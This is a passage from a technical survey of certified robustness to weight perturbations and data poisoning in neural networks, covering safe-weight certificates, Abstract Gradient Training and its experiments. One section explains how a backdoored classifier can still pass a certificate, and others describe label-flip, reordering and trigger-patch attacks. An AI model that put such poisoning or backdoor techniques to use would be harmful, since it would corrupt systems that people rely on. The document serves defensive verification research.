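These figures are hard to reconcile with the stated settings of five boxes per region and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. An interval of that size contains at most 98.76% of one weight's distribution. For 1,000 independent weights, a box therefore contains at most about 0.000004 of the total mass, and the networks had more than 1,000 weights. Five such boxes cannot hold 98% of the mass, so either the boxes were wider or the calculation of mass differed from the published formula. This doesn't call the method's soundness into question, but the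 percentages need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

In the paper's road-sign experiment, a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters had to tell two kinds of sign apart. With ordinary training, the network reached 98% accuracy, but the method could not certify a single image. Training designed for robustness allowed the method to certify 53.8% of 250 images, but accuracy fell to 72%. Wicker and colleagues say their main limitation is the need to divide up the weight space, since both the computation required for the bounds and their looseness grow with the square of the number of neurons.

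### Hardware faults and rounding

Other researchers start from a single weight vector and look for the largest safe box around it. Weng, Zhao and colleagues considered two threats in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020). In a fault sneaking attack, someone alters stored weights so that the model misclassifies a few chosen images but classifies the others as before. In quantisation, an engineer replaces precise weights with coarser ones that take fewer bits.

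For an image x with correct class c, the certificate is a radius ε such that c keeps the highest score as long as no weight changes by more than ε. If only one layer changes, its inputs are known exactly because the earlier layers are intact. The sums its neurons compute are therefore linear in the changed weights, and the method propagates linear bounds from there to the output. It searches for the largest ε at which the lowest possible score for c is still higher than the highest possible score for every other class. When several layers change at once, the sums contain products of unknowns, so the method uses IBP instead.

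Weng and colleagues compared these radii with the weight changes that a fault sneaking attack made in a ten-layer network trained on MNIST.

| Layer changed | Certified radius | Largest weight change in the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,800 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 170 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |

The certified radius shrinks about 4,000-fold from layer 10 back to layer 7, while the size of the attack falls by less than half. This suggests that most of the shrinkage comes from bounds that loosen at every layer they pass through. The comparison is rough because a smaller attack may exist.

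A simpler formula shows how the loosening works. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai, Hsu and colleagues prove that changing the weights of layer N by at most ε changes the gap between the scores of classes i and j by at most

ε · ‖z‖₁ · r_{N+1} · … · r_{L−1} · ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖₁.

Here L is the last layer, z is the input to layer N, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the last-layer weights for the two classes, and r_k is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron of layer k. Each later layer k can multiply the error by up to r_k. If every r_k is 10, moving the weight change three layers earlier divides the certified radius by 1,000, ignoring the difference in z.

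If only the last layer's weights change, each by at most ε, every score moves by at most ε‖z‖₁, where z is the input to that layer. The gap between two scores therefore shrinks by at most 2ε‖z‖₁. For example, if the absolute values of the inputs add up to 10 and the correct class leads by 1, any ε below 0.05 is safe.

Rounding a weight to the nearest multiple of a step q moves it by at most q/2, so the change stays within a certified radius if q is at most twice that radius. For weights between −1 and 1, a radius of 0.0083 allows a step of 0.0166, which takes about 7 bits per weight. A radius of 0.000002 would require about 19 bits. Weng and colleagues used their radii to guide quantisation, and report an improvement of around 10% in the test accuracy of an eight-layer network on images of house numbers. They usually limited the rounding to the median radius over 100 training images. This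 limit exceeded the certified radius for about half of those images, so the gain in accuracy was measured experimentally and is not guaranteed by the certificates.

A small box is a poor model of a flipped bit. Flipping the most significant bit of an 8-bit fixed-point weight between −1 and 1 changes the weight by 1, about 120 times the largest radius in the table. Boxes are a better model of rounding and of analog chips, which add a small error to every weight at once.

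*NNV3* (2026) describes a toolbox for verifying neural networks and introduces ModelStar, a method for handling quantisation, numerical imprecision and hardware faults. ModelStar uses star sets, which, unlike intervals, capture linear relations between quantities. It allows inputs and weights to vary at the same time, and the toolbox currently supports it for fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers.

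### How hard it is to decide whether a box is safe

All these methods are sound but incomplete. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a reason not to expect an efficient complete method. Checking a ReLU network with fixed weights over a region of inputs is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, although a bad input is quick to verify once found. If the weights can also vary within a box, the problem becomes ∀ℝ-complete, or as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. Most complexity theorists expect this to be harder than the fixed-weight problem.

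When weights are uncertain, the network multiplies one unknown by another instead of multiplying unknown activations by constants. Wurm proves that deciding whether a box of weights is safe is hard by encoding equations of the forms a + b = c and a · b = 1 in a network. Each unknown becomes a weight, and the box limits that weight to the unknown's allowed range. The input is always 1, so a neuron whose only incoming weight is a outputs a, and another neuron can multiply this by a second weight. The final output is the sum of the equations' errors, which stays above 0 throughout the box exactly when the equations have no solution. A method that could always decide whether the box is safe could therefore also decide whether the equations have a solution.

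The construction needs only one input, which a single run of the network could check if the weights were fixed. The problem remains as hard when the widths of the box shrink as any chosen inverse power of the number of parameters. So in poisoning, where the last step is to check that a box V of reachable parameters is safe, even a very narrow V can be hard to check in the worst case.

The proof uses weights that appear in two places in the network, as weights in convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open the case in which every weight appears only once and the case in which only one weight is uncertain. The result rules out a compact general translation of the problem into the mixed-integer linear programs that many complete verifiers solve, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. Because it is a worst-case result, it does not imply that boxes around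 ordinary trained networks are hard to check.

### Where the limit on movement comes from

A safe-weight certificate guarantees a model's behaviour if its weights move no further than a given limit. In each of these applications, that limit is established separately from the certificate. For rounding it is half the step size, and for an analog chip it is the manufacturing tolerance. In the Bayesian case, the trained distribution gives the probability that the weights fall within a given range. For a locally invariant domain, which is a connected safe region for later updates, the developer enforces the limit by keeping the updates inside the region.

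None of these methods calculates how far a given poisoning budget can move the weights, and that distance can exceed the certified radii. Suppose training uses a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100, and clips each entry of each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing one example can then move a weight by up to 0.0002 in a single step. That is 100 times the radius for layer 7 in the table, and training takes many steps.

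The Bayesian certificate has the same gap, because poisoning changes the trained distribution. Suppose a Bayesian version of the ten-label model has a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Since H contains every weight from 0.42 upwards, 99.98% of the mass is safe. If two flipped labels move the mean to 0.375 but leave the standard deviation and H unchanged, only 7% is safe.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe the missing analysis as inverting standard verification. A standard verifier fixes the weights and propagates a range of inputs through the network. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) instead propagates a range of weights through training. At every step, this range contains all the weights that any permitted dataset could have produced.

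### A backdoored model with a valid certificate

A model that already contains a backdoor can have a valid safe-weight certificate. Consider a model that computes the score w₁x + w₂t and predicts "positive" if the score is above 0. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the correct label is its sign. The input t is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean examples all have t = 0, so clean training leaves w₂ at its starting value of 0. A poisoner adds examples with x = −1 and t = 1, labelled positive, and training returns w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5.

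Let P be the condition that the model classifies both clean inputs correctly. H then contains every pair with w₁ above 0, whatever the value of w₂. The box with w₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and w₂ between −100 and 100 is a correct certificate for the poisoned model, but it covers only inputs without the trigger. For x = −1 with the trigger, the score is −1 + 5 = 4, and the model wrongly predicts "positive".

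The same can happen in networks of any size. Suppose a backdoored network correctly classifies every image on a finite list of clean test images, with a positive gap between the top two scores. The last-layer formula of Tsai and colleagues then gives a positive safe radius for each image, and the smallest radius defines a valid box for the whole list. Allowing small changes to the images may not expose the backdoor either, because a white patch in the corner of a digit image can change a pixel by as much as 1, while the largest input changes in the 2020 MNIST experiments were 0.025.

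A reachable parameter set would not fix this by itself. In the two-weight example, every parameter vector that the poisoner can reach may have w₁ above 0. If so, R lies inside H and the poisoning certificate is also valid. The fix is to make P cover inputs with the trigger. H then shrinks to the pairs with w₂ strictly between −w₁ and w₁, and the poisoned model falls outside it. The developer could then detect the problem by testing the finished model, without analysing its training.

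This requires the developer to know the trigger, or at least a set of possible triggers small enough to check. Wurm studies the problem of finding a patch, with pixel values from a finite list, that makes a network assign the same class to every input carrying it. For ReLU networks, this problem is one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes. Unless that hierarchy collapses, no procedure can solve it in general with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier. Wurm also cites a construction by Goldwasser and colleagues in which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

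## Computing an outer bound on the parameters training can reach

If training minimises a strongly convex function, a few lines of algebra give a bound on how far poisoning can move the parameters. That derivation doesn't work for a neural network, so a program has to track a set of possible parameters through training instead of a single vector.

### A case solvable by hand

Suppose that training returns the exact minimiser of

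F(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on the example zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the last term penalises large weights. Let the loss on every example be convex and L-Lipschitz in θ, so that moving θ by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld. (L is a number here, not the loss function.) The penalty makes F λ-strongly convex, which means that F rises at least quadratically on every side of its minimiser θ*:

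F(θ) ≥ F(θ*) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

An adversary who replaces n of the N examples turns F into F̃ and moves the minimiser to θ̃. Let d be the distance between θ* and θ̃. Applying the inequality to F at θ̃ and to F̃ at θ*, then adding the results, gives

λd² ≤ [F(θ̃) − F̃(θ̃)] − [F(θ*) − F̃(θ*)].

Within each bracket, the penalty and the unchanged examples cancel. Only n old losses and n new ones remain, each with weight 1/N. Each of these 2n losses changes by at most Ld between θ* and θ̃, so the right-hand side is at most 2nLd/N. Dividing by λd gives

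d ≤ 2Ln / (λN).

The ball of this radius around θ* is an outer bound V. For logistic regression, L is 1 if all inputs have length at most 1. This limit must also apply to the injected examples, since a longer one could have a steeper loss. With 60,000 examples, λ = 0.01 and ten replacements in the whole dataset, the radius is 0.033. The score of a test input of length at most 1 then moves by at most 0.033, so the input keeps its class if its clean score is further than that from the decision boundary.

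The minimiser does not depend on the starting point or on the order of the data, so the bound needs no assumption about either. But real training usually stops before it reaches the minimum. Full-batch gradient descent allows a similar argument at every step, provided that the loss is smooth and the learning rate α is small enough. A step on the same data brings two runs closer together by a factor of at least 1 − αλ, and the replaced examples push them apart by at most 2αLn/N. If dₜ is the distance between the clean and the poisoned run after t steps, then

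dₜ ≤ (1 − αλ) · dₜ₋₁ + 2αLn/N,

and dₜ never exceeds 2Ln/(λN).

In the ten-label example, λ is 1 and α is 0.5. Flipping a label changes its gradient θ − y by exactly 1, so 1 can replace the general factor 2L. With one flip, the distance between the poisoned and clean parameters is at most 0.05 after one step and 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.075 after two. The clean result is 0.525, so every poisoned result lies in [0.45, 0.60], and a single flip can reach either endpoint.

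A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so two runs on the same data may reach different weights, and a small change to the data may lead training to a different minimum. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) cites a proof that computing tight bounds on the final model is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Practical methods therefore compute an outer bound that may be larger than the set of parameters training can reach.

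### Learning from many datasets at once

An early tool of this kind, Antidote by Drews and colleagues, handles decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. The learner picks each question to split the training data into groups that are as uniform in class as possible. Antidote runs this learner on a pair ⟨T, n⟩, which stands for the dataset T and every version of it with up to n examples missing.

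Drews and colleagues illustrate it with 13 points on a line, each white or black. The best single question is whether x is at most 10. Seven white points and two black ones lie on the low side, and four black ones lie on the high side, so the tree labels the input 5 white, with probability 7/9. If up to two points may be missing, there are 92 possible datasets. Antidote avoids training on each one by bounding the counts, which are easy to bound and are all the learner uses from the data. The same question stays best whichever points are missing. The white share on the low side ranges from 5/7, if two white points are missing, to 1, if both black ones are. This is always more than one half, so all 92 trees label the input white.

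When several questions might be best, Antidote keeps all of them. It sometimes has to merge two families of datasets into one pair, which may include datasets from neither family. This is one reason the tool is sound but incomplete. Antidote follows only the path that one test input takes through the tree, so it never has to represent a set of trees. For one image of a handwritten 7, it covered about 10⁴³² datasets in 90 seconds.

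Counts are not enough for a neural network, because a gradient depends on the exact values of the inputs and the current weights. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) therefore uses ranges for the data and carries a set of parameters from one training step to the next.

### One step of Abstract Gradient Training

The simplest version of AGT, which Sosnin and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a box [θᴸ, θᵁ] with a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. The box starts as a single point because the initial parameters are fixed. The program runs ordinary training on the clean data in parallel.

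At each step, the program first computes two pairs of bounds on the gradient of every example i in the batch. The bounds δᵢᴸ and δᵢᵁ hold for the clean example at every θ in the current box, so they account for earlier poisoning. The wider bounds δ̃ᵢᴸ and δ̃ᵢᵁ also hold when the adversary changes the example's input by up to ε and its label by up to ν.

The adversary can change at most n of the batch's b examples. For each parameter separately, the program therefore starts from the sum of the narrower limits and adds the n largest differences that poisoning could make:

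Δᵁ = (1/b) · [Σ δᵢᵁ + the sum of the n largest values of (δ̃ᵢᵁ − δᵢᵁ)],

Δᴸ = (1/b) · [Σ δᵢᴸ + the sum of the n smallest values of (δ̃ᵢᴸ − δᵢᴸ)].

The average gradient of any poisoned batch lies between Δᴸ and Δᵁ. Since training subtracts the gradient, the lower limit on θ uses the upper limit on the gradient, and vice versa:

θᴸ ← θᴸ − αΔᵁ,  θᵁ ← θᵁ − αΔᴸ.

For the ten labels with one flip allowed, the box starts at [0, 0]. There the gradient θ − y is −1 for each of the seven 1s and 0 for each of the three 0s, so the clean gradients sum to −7. A flip can raise or lower this sum by 1, and dividing by ten gives Δᴸ = −0.8 and Δᵁ = −0.6. With α = 0.5, the new box is [0.30, 0.40]. These limits are exact because a flip changes the mean label to 0.6 or 0.8, and the step moves θ from 0 to half of that mean.

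Choosing the n worst examples separately for each parameter keeps the calculation fast, but it allows combinations of changes that no single poisoned batch could produce.

### Bounding the gradients of a network

The remaining work is to bound one example's gradient over a box of parameters. Ordinary training computes a gradient in a forward and a backward pass, and AGT repeats both with intervals. In the forward pass, layer k computes

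ẑₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  zₖ = ReLU(ẑₖ),

starting from z₀ = x and omitting the ReLU in the last layer. The weights Wₖ, the biases bₖ and the layer's inputs are all intervals, as in the safety check for Bayesian networks.

The output interval then gives limits on the derivative of the loss. For the squared error (ŷ − y)² this derivative is 2(ŷ − y), so the program subtracts the label's interval from the output's and doubles the result. The backward pass carries these limits back through the layers:

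∂ℓ/∂ẑₖ = ReLU′(ẑₖ) ∘ ∂ℓ/∂zₖ,

∂ℓ/∂Wₖ = ∂ℓ/∂ẑₖ · zₖ₋₁ᵀ,

∂ℓ/∂bₖ = ∂ℓ/∂ẑₖ,

∂ℓ/∂zₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂ẑₖ.

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The slope ReLU′ is 0 for a negative input and 1 for a positive one. If the interval for ẑₖ contains both negative and positive values, the neuron could be active or inactive, so the program uses the interval [0, 1] for the slope.

For the network f(x) = v · ReLU(wx), with w in [0.9, 1.1] and v in [0.5, 0.7], and the clean example x = 2, y = 1, the forward pass gives [1.8, 2.2] for the hidden neuron's value h and [0.9, 1.54] for the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output then lies in [−0.2, 1.08]. Multiplying this interval by the interval for h gives [−0.44, 2.376] for the gradient with respect to v. The upper limit is exact, but the true minimum is −0.36, because −0.44 combines h = 2.2 with an output of 0.9, and the output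 can only be that low when h is 1.8.

How wide the intervals become depends on whether the adversary changes inputs or labels. In regression, a changed input widens the intervals in both passes, while a changed label enters only at the loss. In classification, a label flip widens the intervals considerably because it changes the label by a full unit, however small ε is. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative for each class is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the labelled class. If any label may flip, the program allows each class to be the labelled one independently of the others, though only one of them can be. Sosnin and colleagues therefore warn that their guarantees are weaker for problems with many classes.

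### Linear bounds in the forward pass

A small network from Lorenz and colleagues shows how intervals lose precision within a single forward pass. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 2], and its output is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Interval arithmetic puts the first ReLU in [0, 4] and the second in [0, 2], so it bounds the output by [−4, 2]. The true maximum is 0, because x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ for nonnegative inputs.

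CROWN, an established algorithm for verifying networks with fixed weights, recovers part of this loss. It replaces each ReLU by a straight line above or below it and keeps the result as a formula in the inputs. In this network x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The other sum lies in [−2, 2], where ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 1. The output is therefore at most

−(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂,

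which is at most 1. That is halfway between the interval limit of 2 and the true maximum of 0.

CROWN works backwards from the output. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the line above a neuron if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the line below if it is negative. In AGT the coefficients are intervals, and an interval such as [−0.1, 0.2] has no definite sign, so Sosnin and colleagues bound such a neuron with a constant instead of a line. Their version is not always tighter than interval bound propagation (IBP), because the product of several interval matrices depends on which pair is multiplied first. They therefore compute both bounds and keep the tighter one for each quantity, which is sound because the true value satisfies both.

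CROWN could in principle bound the backward pass too, but its linear bounds tend to fit the gradient of the loss badly. For the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities and forms part of that gradient, these bounds can be orders of magnitude looser than the constant limits 0 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues got the tightest results by keeping plain intervals for the backward pass.

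### Why the final box is sound

The proof shows by induction that, after every training step, the box contains the parameters of every run on a dataset in T(D). This is true at the start because all runs begin at the same point.

Suppose that after step t − 1 the box contains the run on every dataset D̃ in T(D). The next batch in the run on any such D̃ differs from the clean one in at most n examples. For every parameter, the gradient is at most δᵢᵁ on an unchanged example and at most δ̃ᵢᵁ on a changed one. The average gradient is therefore at most Δᵁ, which includes the n largest possible increases, and by the same reasoning it is at least Δᴸ. Subtracting α times this average from a parameter between θᴸ and θᵁ gives a value between θᴸ − αΔᵁ and θᵁ − αΔᴸ. These are the limits of the new box, so it contains the run on D̃. After the last step, the box is an outer bound V.

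The box is valid even if the adversary watches training and chooses the next poisoned examples after seeing the current parameters, as long as each batch contains at most n of them. The proof does not require convexity or convergence. Sosnin and colleagues state that the approach extends to optimisers that use momentum or adaptive step sizes.

The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but a program rounds. A strictly sound program would round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, use plain intervals in a similar method, where the adversary may slightly change every training example as well as the test input. They point out that the PyTorch library, which AGT's code also uses, does not support sound floating-point arithmetic. They expect the error to be negligible, but a certificate that passes by a margin close to the rounding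 error deserves suspicion.

### Adversaries who can insert anything

The limits δ̃ᵢ exist only if the adversary's changes are bounded. If an inserted example can have a gradient of any size, no finite box contains the reachable set, however precise the analysis. AGT therefore clips every entry of every example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ before averaging. If the adversary may replace n examples, the upper limit assumes that they delete the n examples with the lowest gradients and insert n at the maximum:

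Δᵁ = (1/b) · [the sum of the b − n largest values of δᵢᵁ + nκ].

The lower limit uses the b − n smallest values of δᵢᴸ and subtracts nκ. So n replacements can move a parameter by at most 2ακn/b in a single step, apart from the effect of earlier poisoning. For the ten labels with κ = 1, one arbitrary replacement widens the first box from [0.30, 0.40] to [0.25, 0.40]. The lower limit falls because the adversary can now insert a label below 0.

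Differentially private training also clips gradients, but usually shrinks the whole vector when it is too long. Sosnin and colleagues clip each entry separately because this suits intervals. The certificate holds only for a model trained with the same clipping. If κ is small, clipping also distorts the gradients of honest examples.

Pure removal needs no clipping, because no new gradient enters the batch. The highest possible average is the mean of the b − n largest limits. Data removal also gives tighter boxes than the other perturbations, because the average includes only gradients that the program has already bounded.

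### What the calculation costs

Multiplying two interval matrices takes at most four times as long as multiplying two ordinary ones. With IBP, the time per training step therefore grows in proportion to b · K · w², as in ordinary training, where b is the number of examples in a batch and the network has K layers of w neurons each. With CROWN bounds, it grows in proportion to b · K² · w³. The program also needs limits on each example's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training needs only the average gradient.

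Sosnin and colleagues report that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But in their timings, a training step took 1.3 times as long for a self-driving model, 1.5 times for handwritten digits, 2.1 times for household power data and 9.6 times for retinal scans. Each box is valid only for the budget used to compute it, so a developer who wants the largest certifiable n has to repeat the calculation for several values, and then bound the model's output over the final box for each test input.

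This still takes far less computation than training on every possible dataset. Sosnin and colleagues also describe polytopes, which can represent relations between parameters, such as a limit on the sum of two of them, and mixed-integer programs, which can represent the training steps exactly. Both take far longer to compute than boxes.

### Why the box grows

The first step on the ten labels gave the exact limits [0.30, 0.40]. In the second, θ can be anywhere in this box. The gradient θ − y now lies in [−0.7, −0.6] for each 1 and in [0.3, 0.4] for each 0. The upper limits add up to −3 and the lower ones to −4. After allowing for one flip, Δᵁ is −0.2 and Δᴸ is −0.5. The new box is

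[0.30 + 0.5 × 0.2, 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.5] = [0.40, 0.65].

The reachable values of θ run only from 0.45 to 0.60. The model is acceptable if θ is at least 0.42, so no attack exists, but the certificate still fails.

The limit of 0.40 combines the lowest θ, 0.30, with the gradient at the highest θ, 0.40, though no single run can have both. In this problem a run with a higher θ also has a higher gradient, so each update brings the runs closer together. Interval subtraction ignores this dependence of the gradient on θ. The true update, 0.5θ + 0.5m, halves the gap between two runs, while the interval version multiplies it by 1.5. Both then add 0.1 for the uncertainty in m caused by the flip. After t steps the width of the box is 0.2(1.5ᵗ − 1), while the true width is 0.2(1 − 0.5ᵗ).

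| Steps | Width of the AGT box | Distance between lowest and highest reachable value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 11.33 | 0.200 |

After ten steps, the box runs from about −5.0 to 6.4, although θ cannot leave the range 0 to 1. The true width stays just below 0.2 no matter how long training continues.

Rewriting the update as 0.5θ + 0.5m before applying intervals removes the problem and gives exactly [0.45, 0.60]. The update for a deep network cannot be rewritten so simply, but the mixed-integer methods achieve something similar by solving for a whole training step at once.

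Lorenz and colleagues show that this growth is general. When interval arithmetic subtracts one range from another, their widths add up. Each update therefore widens the box by α times the width of the gradient's range, and the box can never shrink. For convex problems with a single optimum, they also find that interval training starts to diverge once the box contains that optimum. The gradient's range then includes both signs, so it no longer determines which way the parameters will move. An exact method would instead converge whenever ordinary gradient descent converges on every permitted dataset.

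Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training should take few steps and that the steps should be small. These recommendations can conflict, because small steps limit how much the box grows per step but do not help if training has to cover the same distance. In the example with ten labels, it takes 13 steps with α = 0.1 to bring θ as close to the mean label as two steps with α = 0.5. The box is then 0.49 wide, about twice as wide as after the two larger steps. A single step with α = 1 reaches the mean exactly, and its box of width 0.2 is also exact.

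Large batches help more reliably, because each poisoned label changes the mean less. With 1,000 labels, of which 700 are 1s, one flip changes the mean by only 0.001. The box is 0.0025 wide after two steps, and the certificate at 0.42 succeeds. But each step still multiplies the existing width by 1.5, and the certificate fails from the 14th step onwards. With a hundred times as much data, the box takes only about eleven more steps to reach any given width. This is why Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to get a meaningful guarantee.

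For a deep network, the box may widen because training runs drift apart, but also because the bounds are loose, and this looseness tends to grow exponentially with the number of layers. The width of the box alone does not show how much of the growth comes from each cause.

### What the assumptions leave out

AGT fixes the order of the data, the initial parameters and the hyperparameters. Fixing each one excludes some attacks, or some ordinary practice that would let the data influence training in another way.

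Assuming a fixed order excludes an adversary who rearranges the data. Suppose training goes through the ten labels once, in two batches of five, with α = 0.5. If m₁ and m₂ are the mean labels of the batches, training returns 0.25m₁ + 0.5m₂. The result is 0.45 if all three 0s are in the second batch and 0.60 if they are all in the first. An adversary who changes no label can therefore cover the same range as one who flips a label under full-batch training. However, the box computed for a fixed order with a budget of n = 0 would still have zero width.

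Sosnin and colleagues mention that the assumption can be dropped by taking the most extreme gradients from the whole dataset instead of the current batch. In the two-batch example without poisoning, this gives [0.20, 0.50] after the first step and [0.15, 0.90] after the second. The box covers every order but is five times as wide as the true range.

Deleting or inserting examples can also unintentionally change the order of the others. AGT assumes that a removed example leaves a gap in its batch. But in a data loader that reads down a list, a deletion moves every later example up one place, so each later full batch loses one example and gains another. A certificate for replacements can cover this if its budget per batch is large enough. If the loader shuffles the data using a random permutation that depends on the dataset's size, one deletion may rearrange the whole dataset, and the certificate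 no longer applies.

The assumption of fixed initial parameters matters most in fine-tuning, where the starting weights come from earlier training. An AGT certificate for the fine-tuning stage takes those weights as given. If someone poisoned the earlier training data, the weights may already contain a backdoor, and a small box around a backdoored model gives little assurance that the model is safe. In principle, AGT can start from a box of initial parameters instead of a single point, but the bounds would be wider from the first step.

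The bound assumes fixed hyperparameters, so it does not cover the common practice of choosing the learning rate or the number of steps using results on held-out data. An adversary who can influence those results can influence the choice. A developer can cover a short list of candidate settings by computing a box for each and requiring all the boxes to be safe. Early stopping is easier to cover because a single run already produces a box for every step. An adversary may also be able to influence how data is prepared before training. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues compress images with a method that ignores the labels, which is valid because their adversary can change only labels.

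The last assumption is that the budget n applies to each batch separately, because the 2024 algorithm does not track which examples the adversary has already changed. It even lets the adversary poison the same example differently each time it appears. This makes the box larger than a fixed dataset would require, but never too small. A budget per batch and a budget per dataset are equivalent if every batch contains the whole dataset.

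For smaller batches, Sosnin and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee against an adversary who does not know the order of the training data. If batches are filled at random, few will contain many more poisoned examples than average. Suppose that 100 of 60,000 examples are poisoned and that training makes one pass through ten random batches of 6,000. The average batch contains ten poisoned examples, and the probability that any batch contains more than 25 is below 1 in 20,000. A certificate that allows n = 25 poisoned examples per batch therefore covers all 100 with near certainty. In the worst case, where all the poisoned examples could fall in one batch, it covers only 25.

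## Experiments that certify models from reachable-set bounds

In their 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues ran AGT on data about household electricity use, handwritten digits, retinal scans and driving. They counted the budget n per batch in every experiment. They report most results as certified accuracy, a proven lower limit on the accuracy of any model trained under the stated budget. For models that predict a number, they report an upper limit on mean squared error instead.

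### Household power use

The electricity dataset is the largest, with about two million examples of 11 features each. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons was trained for one pass over the data in batches of 10,000, about 205 steps. The error bound remained informative even at n = 10,000, which allows the adversary to alter every example in the dataset by a small amount.

Sosnin and colleagues then held the attack constant, allowing it to shift the features of up to 100 examples per batch by at most 0.01, and varied the network and training settings. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster, but also made the bound loosen faster. Larger batches gave tighter bounds.

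Part of the batch-size effect comes from a weaker adversary. With 205 batches, n = 100 covers up to 20,500 altered examples if they are spread evenly. Doubling the batch size halves the number of batches in a single pass, and therefore this total.

The effect of depth is also hard to interpret, because interval bounds loosen with every layer whether or not deeper networks are easier to poison. Comparisons between attacks have a similar problem. On half-moons, a toy problem with two interleaved crescents of points, flipping five labels per batch widened the bounds about as much as altering the features of 200 examples. This may reflect how intervals handle labels more than which attack does more damage.

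On the power data, bounding the forward pass with CROWN gave narrower parameter ranges than using interval bound propagation (IBP) for deeper networks, but IBP could do better for shallow, wide ones.

### How loose the boxes can be

In their 2025 paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Sosnin and colleagues repeat these case studies and add a small problem for which they could compute the exact limits. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 half-moon points for 14 steps, and the adversary could flip one label. The table gives the width of the final box, summed over the ten parameters.

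| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear program for the whole run | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact program, solved one step at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact program for the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The exact box is the smallest possible, because some label flip attains each of its limits. The interval box is 22 times as wide. Solving each step exactly but passing only a box to the next step removes less than half of the excess, so most of it arises between steps, where a box discards the relations among parameters. The budget also contributes, because the interval method allows a flip in every batch, while the program for the whole run allows only one in the dataset.

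The width of the interval box is a poor guide to what the adversary can do, and a failed certificate is not evidence that a successful attack exists. A developer who had only the box might mistakenly conclude that a single wrong label could ruin this classifier. The problem was chosen to be hard for intervals, since with so few examples one label has a large influence on each gradient. But the larger experiments have no exact answer to compare with, so nobody knows how much of the width of their boxes reflects parameters the adversary can reach.

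### Fine-tuned image models

In the retinal-scan experiment, Sosnin and colleagues considered a developer who fine-tunes a working model on suspect data. The dataset has 97,477 scans in one healthy class and three diseased ones. The model, which has two convolutional layers followed by a dense layer of 100 neurons, only has to tell healthy scans from diseased ones. The researchers first trained it without the rarest disease class, drusen, using a method that makes it robust to small changes in the images. They then froze the convolutional layers and fine-tuned the rest on batches of 6,000 scans, 3,000 of which showed drusen and might be poisoned.

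If the adversary can change only labels, the certified accuracy falls to the accuracy of the pre-trained model at about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. With fewer wrong labels than that, fine-tuning on the suspect data is guaranteed to leave the model more accurate on these test scans than it was before. With more, the guarantee lapses, though fine-tuning may still help. (The paper's appendix gives a different mix, with 30% new data per batch. In that case 600 scans would be a third of the suspect ones.)

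If the adversary can change only the images, the bound reaches the same level at about 500 scans with changes of 0.02 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, or about five grey levels in an 8-bit image. Here the certificate tolerates more wrong labels than altered images, the reverse of the half-moons result. The frozen layers may explain this, since they widen the intervals for an altered image before it reaches the part being trained but do not affect labels.

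The bounds are weaker against an adversary who can insert arbitrary scans and labels, and computing them requires clipping the gradients at κ. Both papers state that increasing κ raises certified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. The algorithm implies the opposite, because a smaller κ limits how far an inserted example can move the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also found tighter bounds with smaller clipping values in their generalisation experiments. The two papers probably mean that stronger clipping, which is a smaller κ, has these effects.

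The driving model predicts a steering angle from a camera image, using four convolutional layers and three dense ones. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned the dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, in batches of 10,000. They assumed that someone might have altered the recorded angles. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video. The error bound worsened as the number of altered angles per batch, n, grew, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each angle could move. To illustrate the bounds, they drew the range of possible predictions on the camera images, assuming 300 angles per batch were altered by at most 0.01 each.

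### Changing the training data and the test input together

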